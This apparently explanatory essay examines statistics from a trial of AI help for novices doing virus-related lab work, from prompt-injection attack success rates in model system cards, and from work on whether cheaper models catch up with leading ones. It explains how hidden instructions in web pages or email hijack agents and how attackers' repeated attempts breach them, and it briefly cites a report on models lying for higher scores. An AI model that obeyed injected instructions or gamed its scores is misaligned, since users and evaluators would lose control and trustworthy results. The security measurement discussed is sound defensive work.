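*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI. METR's programmers, by contrast, each did some tasks with AI allowed and some without it. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers have since cited the trial as evidence that AI gives novices little help or that it may help them modestly, and have said that the models it tested are out of date.

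### Eight weeks in the laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models already beat experts on written tests. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But written tests don't measure whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a chatbot's help.

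The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Staff set the goals and taught laboratory safety but gave no technical instructions.

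The primary outcome, the result a study names in advance as its main test, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |
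| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant.

### What the main result leaves open

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with AI having no effect, but also with a range of other effects. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in novices' completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. The AI group's completion rate could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's.

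The internet group's lead means almost nothing, because if one more person in the AI group had finished and one fewer in the internet group, the AI group would have led by 6.5% to 5.3%. The significance test was also one-sided. It could detect only a benefit from AI, so it could not have shown that AI held novices back, however large the gap.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power. The tasks were much harder than their pilot work had suggested. The researchers had expected 58.5% of the internet group to assemble the DNA, but 18% did.

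Only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily miss a large relative benefit. If AI doubled the odds of completion, the rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size would detect the change only 36% of the time. Even if AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would detect the change 73% of the time. Five people in the internet group finished, so 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the result to reach significance.

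The trial contradicted expectations on one measure of the benefit but not on another. In a companion survey, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial rules out the expected gain of 15 percentage points, because its upper limit is 6.9 points, but not the expected 2.25-fold increase, because its upper limit there is 2.62. The results differ because both trial groups did much worse than forecast. The difference in points is more useful for estimating how many extra novices could finish the work, but it may be a poor guide to the effect on people who start with more skill.

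### Other outcomes from the same laboratory

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its success rate was higher, but not quite significantly so (P = 0.059; the usual threshold is 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because dropouts after random assignment can make the two groups less alike.

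Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into steps and found that the AI group did better on 21 of 22. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports 16 of 17, which is consistent with counting only the core tasks. Both figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so a group that leads early tends to stay ahead. The counts also depend on how each step is defined. For virus production, the step analysis used a lower threshold than the prespecified milestone for partial success, which ten people in each group reached.

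To get more from the data, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model, which combines initial assumptions about the likely size of an effect with the results. Their model treats AI's effects on the five tasks as related, so tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. These are some of the ratios the paper reports, with a number above 1 favouring AI:

| Analysis | AI success rate divided by internet success rate | 95% interval |
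|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, from the counts (primary outcome) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 |
| Core tasks, Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, Bayesian model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The estimate for the core tasks therefore changes direction, from 0.79 to 1.32, when the model includes the other results. The model's estimated probability that AI helps with a typical task is 85.5%.

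The AI group had higher success rates on two of the three core tasks, but fewer of its members completed all three. This can happen because completing all three depends on whether the same people succeed each time. If success on each task were independent, multiplying the three rates would give 2.0% for the AI group (between one and two people) and 1.2% for the internet group (about one person). In fact, four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three, because successes clustered in the same participants, just as a model's successes cluster on the same problems when it attempts a benchmark repeatedly. Participants also had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus.

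Active Site's summary reports completion rates of 5% and 7%, then gives a likely effect for an average novice of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the Bayesian model, but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty in the two percentages, where the interval is much wider (0.24 to 2.62).

### Naming the main outcome in advance

Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome before the trial began. Otherwise they could have led with cell growth among regular attenders and truthfully announced that AI significantly improved novices' laboratory work. The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely at least one is to look significant by chance. With ten independent outcomes, no real effects and a 5% significance threshold, that chance is 40%. Researchers who register a primary outcome can still emphasise a favourable secondary result, but anyone can check the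 registration and see that they have done so. Other researchers have tested how this emphasis affects readers of medical abstracts.

Participants had received too little material to reach the original threshold for successful virus production, so after the trial the team lowered it to a fifth of that level. The team also replaced its planned significance test with one suited to rare outcomes. It made both changes before learning which participants had used AI, so it couldn't have chosen them to favour either group.

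The trial had committed to a main outcome that proved uninformative. Of the 153 people, 144 failed the main test, so the headline result depends on the nine who passed. The Bayesian estimates use far more of the data, but the team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimates are weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have given. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. Registering the combined analysis as a secondary outcome would also have helped, since the team already planned to collect the necessary data.

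Naming one analysis in advance also doesn't show that other reasonable analyses would agree with it. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees. They asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards, which send a player off, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Each team had to decide, for example, whether to adjust for a player's position or league, and how to handle referees who gave more red cards than others. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables.

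The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the spread.

The split of 20 to 9 is a poor measure of how much the teams disagreed, because two nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, as the biology trial's estimates of 1.25 and 1.28 for growing cells did. The range of estimates, from 0.89 to 2.93, is stronger evidence of disagreement. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data and attributed much of the spread to a vague question that the teams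 had interpreted differently. For example, an analyst who adjusts for position is asking whether referees treat two defenders of different skin tones differently, while one who doesn't is asking whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards overall.

The biology trial's 0.79 and 1.42 also measure different things, the first about finishing three particular tasks and the second about a typical task. When Hong and colleagues tried four versions of their Bayesian model, the combined estimates were broadly similar, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

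### Little help, a modest benefit or outdated models

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that AI gave "no significant uplift" and that one fewer person finished with AI than without it. Joe Torres, another senior author, told the newspaper that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. The data support this if the concern is that mid-2025 models would enable many novices to do such work.

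The trial's results also count against a very large relative effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This trial's upper limit was 2.62, well below fivefold. But the one-person difference is not evidence that AI was useless, and Hong and colleagues conclude only that the models "did not substantially increase" completion.

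The same newspaper article reports Righetti's view that people shouldn't dismiss the success of some novices. It describes them as able to "synthesise a virus", which overstates what they did. They completed separate, partly simplified tasks in an equipped laboratory, using supplied materials, and never had to join the tasks into one continuous process.

Active Site calls the results a "positive trend". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise reports no significant improvement on the tasks but modest gains in intermediate progress. That is a fair summary, as long as readers don't take the estimate of 1.42 as an established 42% improvement, since the interval around it includes a 26% reduction.

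The third reading is that the tested models are out of date. Righetti calls the trial a snapshot of mid-2025 and notes that companies released four new frontier models during it. The best evidence that this matters is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reanalyses participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In part of the DNA task, participants had to choose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task, so it looked as if most had failed for lack of practical skill.

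Many of the 56, however, had requested several materials, including the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that only 33 had chosen correctly, four of whom then used the wrong method. Counting only the remaining 29 people raises the apparent success rate in the practical part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

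If the 31 people who used the wrong materials or method had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the DNA task, or 32% instead of 16%. This calculation is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory. The calculation also covers only one of the three core tasks. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect a larger benefit from newer models, but measuring that benefit would require another laboratory trial.

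Better models may also fail to help people who use them badly. In the trial, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Righetti warns that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so the results could underestimate what practised users might achieve.

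Computer-based studies have found much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites one, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Its 57 participants answered questions or completed programming tasks, so they did none of the practical work that most people in the laboratory trial failed to complete.

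The newer evidence has the same gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. The trial compared Reflection's model with Kimi K3, not with the internet alone, to test whether releasing the new model would add to the existing risk. Reflection states that the study's result was not statistically significant and that its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

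The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run before each release. This would work only for models whose safeguards a company can still tighten after release.

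## Prompt injection: attack success rates by attempts, setting and safeguards

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Developers test how well their agents resist these attacks, and they report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of targets, for which the attacker achieves a defined goal. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 included a chart of how often an attacker succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

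| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was harder to trick than any other frontier model. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", agreed in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that the chart showed a clear improvement, but mainly concluded that people who build applications must still assume a motivated attacker will get through. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* adds in its headline that the model still falls to strong attacks "alarmingly often". Readers need the comparison to choose between models, but to decide whether to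 let an agent read private email they need the attack success rate itself.

### One model, several rates

The figures below come from the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic publishes with each major model. Each row covers a single model, with its extended reasoning mode on.

| What changes | Model and test | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Opus 5, coding | 0.56% of attempts | 33% of scenarios (13 of 40) |
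| Number of attempts | Opus 5, mixed tasks | 0.2% at one attempt | 2.0% within 15 |
| Attacker | Opus 4.5, operating a computer by its screen, 200 attempts | 0% with the original attacker | 78.6% with a stronger one |
| Safeguards | Opus 4.8, web browser | 0.5% of attempts with safeguards | 31.5% without |

In the coding test, Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, across 13 scenarios. The share of scenarios breached at least once is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a pass, so it cannot fall as the attacker gets more attempts.

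Whether a report counts attempts or scenarios can also change which model looks safer. In the same coding test, Anthropic found that 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, three times the 2.34% rate against its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Yet at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and in 24 with Opus 4.7.

An attack success rate also depends on how the test judges whether an attack worked. For its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used another Claude model as the judge. It rarely missed a successful attack but sometimes counted a failed one as successful, so the published rate was probably too high. Later browser tests use a program that checks what happened. The rate also depends on which attacks are included in the denominator. Some of these tests count only the attacks that the agent encountered, because a less capable agent may never reach the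 page that contains one.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success, whatever had happened before, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^k

This gives 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured rate of 33.6%, and 99% for 100 attempts, far above the measured 63.0%.

Differences between targets can produce this pattern. Suppose that 37% of targets never give way, and that each attempt at any of the others has a 7.5% chance of success. The expected rates are then:

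- One attempt: 0.63 × 0.075 = 4.7%
- Ten attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) = 34%
- 100 attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^100) = 63%

These invented values almost reproduce the published results. By the hundredth attempt, the attacker has breached nearly every target that can be breached, so further attempts achieve almost nothing. A company whose agent resembled one of the vulnerable targets would then face a risk close to 100% rather than 63%.

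Attempts can also be related to each other. An agent that has ignored one attack will probably ignore a close copy of it, so the second attempt adds little. By the formula above, the 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 were only as effective as about 21 independent ones. Three percentages aren't enough to tell how much of that gap comes from differences between targets and how much from similar attempts. Later attempts would instead be more likely to succeed if the attacker learned from each failure.

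Anthropic published enough detail for Opus 5 to show that some scenarios were more vulnerable than others. When the model operated a computer by its screen, 15 of 2,800 attack attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all against one of the 14 scenarios. Applying the formula to 0.54% would predict about nine breached scenarios after 200 attempts each, rather than one.

The relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone trying to steal one company's files may get many attempts, though each raises the risk of detection. An attacker who plants an instruction on a public web page may get only one attempt per agent but reach many agents. At a success rate of 0.2%, a page read by 100,000 agents would compromise about 200 of them.

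### A different setting and a stronger attacker

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports prompt injection success rates of both 0% and 78.6%. In a coding environment, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks, even with 200 attempts per target and no safeguards. When the model used a computer's graphical interface with extended reasoning on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded and the attacker breached 78.6% of targets within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced those figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

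The contrast between 0% and 78.6% combines two changes, because the graphical test used a stronger attacker as well as a different setting. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0% against the original attacker, so Anthropic worked with the security company Gray Swan to find a variant that would put more pressure on its models. Against the original attacker, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% in the graphical setting with extended reasoning. These results therefore don't show how much the setting contributed. The technology news site VentureBeat nevertheless described the comparison as moving "that same attack" from one setting to another, and concluded that narrow, constrained settings are the safest.

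The coding result did not last either. Anthropic later worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger attacker for coding, with Opus 4.6 as one of its practice targets. That attacker produced the 7.03% success rate against Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warns against comparing this rate with results in earlier cards. A reader who compared them would think that coding agents had become much less secure, when the main change was in the test.

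### What safeguards change

The same problem of interpretation arises with safeguards, which are separate programs that inspect what an agent reads or is about to do. For Opus 4.8's browser test, professional attackers prepared 129 web environments, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic published results for three configurations of the same model.

| Opus 4.8 in a browser | Successful attempts | Environments breached |
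|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (62.8%) |
| Safeguards at its release in May 2026 | 0.5% | 5 of 129 (3.9%) |
| Strongest safeguards, reported with Opus 5 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 (0.8%) |

The 31.5% rate doesn't apply to users of Anthropic's Cowork product, because Cowork always runs with some safeguards. It might apply to a developer who builds an agent directly on the model. VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which rate applies to them.

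Safeguards helped much less when Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen. The share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of breached scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14. Anthropic explains that the extra breach came from a single success in 200 attempts, so it is not evidence that the safeguards did harm. Results also depend on the version of the safeguards. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with new ones.

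An attack success rate doesn't measure how much safeguards reduce an agent's usefulness. An agent that refused to open any web page would score 0% but be useless. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 in the coding test, but Anthropic preferred its balance between stopping attacks and wrongly flagging harmless material. The tables of attack success rates don't include false alarms, so a buyer can't use them to check that judgement.

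Opus 5, released in July 2026, had an attack success rate of 3.7% in the browser without safeguards and 0% with the strongest ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the 0% result, which is weaker evidence than the headline implies. If the 129 environments were a random sample, a true rate of about 2.3% would still be compatible with no breaches. The attacks were also developed against Opus 4.7, so they may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 5 or its safeguards. Opus 4.8's rate was also nearly zero on the previous browser test, until professionals wrote harder attacks.

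Claude Mythos 5 also had a 0% attack success rate with the strongest safeguards, compared with 29.7% without them. The safeguards therefore mostly explain Opus 5's 0% rate, and customers who use Opus 5 without them should not rely on that result.

### When two rates can be compared

Anthropic's cards also suggest an improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning that disappears on a revised version of the benchmark, which uses attacks collected by Gray Swan. With extended reasoning, the attack success rate within 100 attempts was 63.0% for Opus 4.5 in the November 2025 card and 21.7% for Opus 4.6 in the card published three months later. But the later card gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5. The 63.0% appears to come from a wider set that includes attacks by users themselves, which Anthropic has since stopped reporting, and Gray Swan had also corrected errors in the grading.

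In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions that together are enough to make comparisons of attack success rates meaningful. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goal and resources, and on what counts as success.

- **Conceptual coherence** requires the two underlying probabilities to be worth comparing for the claim in question.
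- **Measurement validity** requires each published rate to be an accurate measure of its probability.

Chouldechova and colleagues use examples of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model comply with a harmful request, but their reasoning also applies to prompt injection. In one example, researchers reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older method, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But they judged their own method on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the older method on just one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries would be 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the researchers' comparison to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample or a confidence interval would not fix it,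 because the two rates measure different things.

Even with equal numbers of attempts, the judge can create a false difference. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other. As with COMPAS, equal overall accuracy conceals unequal errors, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

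The newest comparison in Anthropic's cards comes closer to meeting these conditions. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a benchmark built with Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other developers. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

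Anthropic tested Claude models without extra safeguards, while rival models may have had them. That difference would favour the rivals, so it can't explain Claude's lead. Competitors had attacked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro itself when the attacks were collected, so Anthropic says that model's result is not directly comparable.

The benchmark stops at 15 attempts, whereas the Opus 4.5 chart went to 100. If the chance of success against each target stayed the same on every attempt, the 2.0% success rate would rise to at most about 13% after 100 attempts. An attacker who learned from failures could succeed more often.

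In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest prompt injection rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Opus 5's rate in July was 2.0%, also within 15 attempts, but this doesn't show that it is more secure than Gemini 4 Argon, because the news reports don't establish that the two tests used the same attacks or scenarios.

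Anthropic has changed its measure again. Its results for Claude Fable 5.1 include cases in which a safeguard passes the request to Opus 4.8, so they describe the two models together.

Some studies also use "prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker talks to the model directly. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of this kind. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% of the time against Opus 4.6. Attacks over a longer conversation succeeded more often against GPT-5.4 (24.7%) than against Opus 4.6 (16.2%). These figures don't measure how the models handle instructions hidden in a web page.

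### What developers publish

In spring 2026, a reader who wanted to compare developers' own figures had little to work with. VentureBeat set out what four companies had published:

| Developer | Prompt injection results |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | Success rates in four settings, with repeated attempts in all four and results with and without safeguards in three |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | One robustness score of 0.963, for known attacks through connectors (links to other services) |
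| Google (Gemini 3) | A claim of increased resistance, without a rate |
| Meta (Llama) | Rates for its separate safeguards on a public benchmark: 17.6% without them and 1.75% with them |

Of the four companies, Anthropic published the highest prompt injection success rates that spring, including 31.5% for the browser. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that failed, it corresponds to a success rate of 3.7%, which makes Anthropic's model look more than eight times as vulnerable. But OpenAI tested known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic used attacks that professionals had written to defeat a recent Claude model. On the shared benchmark in the Opus 5 card, OpenAI's model was the more vulnerable one. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

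Fuller disclosure can therefore make a developer look worse than a competitor whose model is easier to attack. A company that reports four settings, several attempt counts and results without safeguards gives journalists more high numbers to choose from, and also more low ones, such as the zero in the headline about Opus 5. VentureBeat takes a similar view, calling the 31.5% the only solid figure in the comparison.

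The choice of scale also affects how bad a result looks. OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which looks like a small change. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI published both scores but, according to VentureBeat, did not describe the change as a regression. Anthropic, by contrast, said that Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7.

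Publishing less is not evidence of a weak model. Google gave no rate for Gemini 3, yet Gemini 4 has the best result in Gray Swan's tracker. Buyers have no basis for assuming that an unreported rate is low or high, and VentureBeat advises treating a setting without a published rate as untested.

Developers are penalized less for openness in a shared test, because their results appear side by side under the same rules. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it also works with companies whose models it ranks, including Anthropic and Nvidia, so readers have reason to want it to disclose the attacks, judges and safeguard settings in its evaluations too.

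## Leading and cheaper models: whether the gap is closing

To judge whether one model is catching up with another, readers need a scale on which a gap of a given size means the same thing in each period. In this invented example, a cheaper model and a leading one both improve over three periods.

| | Cheaper model | Leading model | Gap in accuracy | Cheaper model's errors for each error by the leader |
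|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90% | 99% | 9 points | 10 |
| Period 2 | 99% | 99.99% | 1 point | 100 |
| Period 3 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 0.1 points | 1,000 |

In percentage points the gap has almost closed. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of error, it has grown from one to three.

A company that uses AI to process 1,000 invoices a day, with staff correcting the mistakes, cares about the percentage-point difference in error rates. The cheaper model made 90 more mistakes a day than the leader in period 1 and about one more in period 3. Another company wants an agent to finish a 1,000-step job without a mistake. Neither model could do this in period 1. In period 2, the leader succeeded 90% of the time and the cheaper model almost never did. In period 3, the success rates were 99.9% and 37%, so the gap for this company grew from zero to 90 points and then narrowed to about 63.

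### Why some metrics must converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out which metrics will eventually show cheaper models catching up. It compares two hypothetical developers, a cheaper one that never raises its training budget and a leading one whose budget grows exponentially. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. Effective compute, the amount of computation used in training adjusted for those improvements, starts at C₀ for both developers and multiplies each year by *a* for the cheaper one and by *b* for the leader. With the paper's illustrative growth rates, *a* is about 3.8 and *b* is about 11.4.

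Let P(C) be a model's score when its effective compute is C. The score must change smoothly and never fall as C rises. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if, for any b > a > 1 and any starting point,

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

On a meek metric, the leader's extra spending eventually makes no difference. They call the other metrics "mighty".

Any metric with an upper limit is meek, meaning that the gap between leading and cheaper models shrinks towards zero. If both developers' compute grows without end, both scores approach the same maximum. Accuracy, for example, can't exceed 100%, so under these assumptions the gap in accuracy must close, however much more the leader spends.

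For a metric with no upper limit, whether the gap closes depends on how fast the metric grows. If P is log C, the gap is t × (log b − log a), which grows forever. If P is log log C, the gap settles at log(log b / log a), or about 0.6 with the growth rates above. An unbounded metric is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C falls to zero. (The proof also requires that the slope of P against log log C eventually moves in only one direction.) Hardly any unbounded metric in use is likely to pass this test, because log log C grows so slowly that squaring the compute, from 10^25 operations to 10^50, adds only 0.69 to it.

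A bounded metric often has a related unbounded metric that can keep changing after the bounded one levels off. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. Engines' win rates against people have converged, but their ratings against each other can keep rising. Their safety example is the share of tests in which a model misbehaves, which can't exceed 100%. If that share halved every year while the harm per incident tripled because models were more capable, expected harm would still rise by 50% a year.

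### The earlier argument about sudden abilities

Fogelson and colleagues extend an argument from an earlier paper. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that larger models seem to gain some abilities suddenly because of how success is scored. If an answer counts as correct only when every token (a word or part of a word) is right, steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden leap. Office work that must meet all ten requirements of a rubric is scored in a similar way.

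Jason Wei, who led an earlier paper on these abilities, replied that people want a fully correct answer for tasks such as arithmetic. Du and colleagues (2024) later found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their training error fell below a threshold, even on metrics that give partial credit. The choice of metric therefore explains some apparent leaps but perhaps not all.

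The same reasoning connects accuracy with the number of nines, as in 99.9%. If the error per token falls as a power of compute, the error rate ε on whole answers follows

log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − constant

when errors are rare. Accuracy then converges while the number of nines diverges, as in the invented example. By the estimates of α that Fogelson and colleagues cite, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. With the leader's compute growing 11.4-fold a year, that would take nearly two years. Real progress can be much faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test on furniture assembly in which AI scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. The formula is therefore more useful for classifying metrics than for predicting how soon a gap will close.

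### From the long run to the present

The result for bounded metrics assumes that both developers move along the same curve. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leaders may keep some advances secret, but argue that cheaper models still catch up as long as some progress is shared. That is true if secrets only help the leader improve faster. If private data let the leader reach 99% on a benchmark where everyone else stalls at 95%, a four-point gap would remain. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) notes that closed labs may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, which could give them this kind of advantage.

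The assumption that compute grows exponentially matters less than changes in the tests, because Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same metrics are meek if compute grows as a power of time. Evaluators replace benchmarks that models have nearly solved, so a regulator who always follows the hardest current benchmark could see a wide gap every year, even though the gap on each old benchmark closes.

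Convergence in the long run also gives no date. On a bounded metric the gap first grows and then shrinks, and it can still be growing when a government has to act. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this by applying METR's trend in time horizons to a leading model and to one that never gets more than GPT-4's training budget. The formulas in their published code give these gaps:

| | Gap in success rate, December 2026 | Largest gap |
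|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 4 minutes | About 6 points, shrinking | 10 points, around the start of 2025 |
| Tasks that take a person 4 hours | About 40 points, growing | 47 points, around the start of 2028 |

They describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and cheaper models have done better than the curves imply. By the same formulas, a developer with a fixed budget would now be 20 months behind and would fall another five months behind each year. Measured lags for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are mostly three to seven months. Larger budgets can't fully explain these smaller lags. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, used about a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, yet it scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

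Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Mowshowitz attributes some of the later model's ability to distillation from Claude and many of its gains to its large size. A developer of cheaper models that learns from the leader's outputs is doing more than following the same curve more slowly, so it could stay close for reasons the theory leaves out.

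Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on AI chips can preserve a lead if the capability that matters is unbounded, but can only delay a rival if it is bounded. A delay may be all that a government wants, for example to fix vulnerable software before the rival catches up. Officials then need an estimate of how long the delay will last, which a theorem about limits can't provide.

Their argument is more useful for dangers that depend on a fixed threshold, such as whether a model can reliably guide a novice through a key step in making a weapon. If progress continues, cheap models will eventually cross any threshold that leading models cross, so safeguards on the leading models alone won't be enough. But in a contest where attackers and defenders both use AI, a tiny lead may decide who wins, even if the gap on a metric is vanishing.

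### How spending changes the ranking

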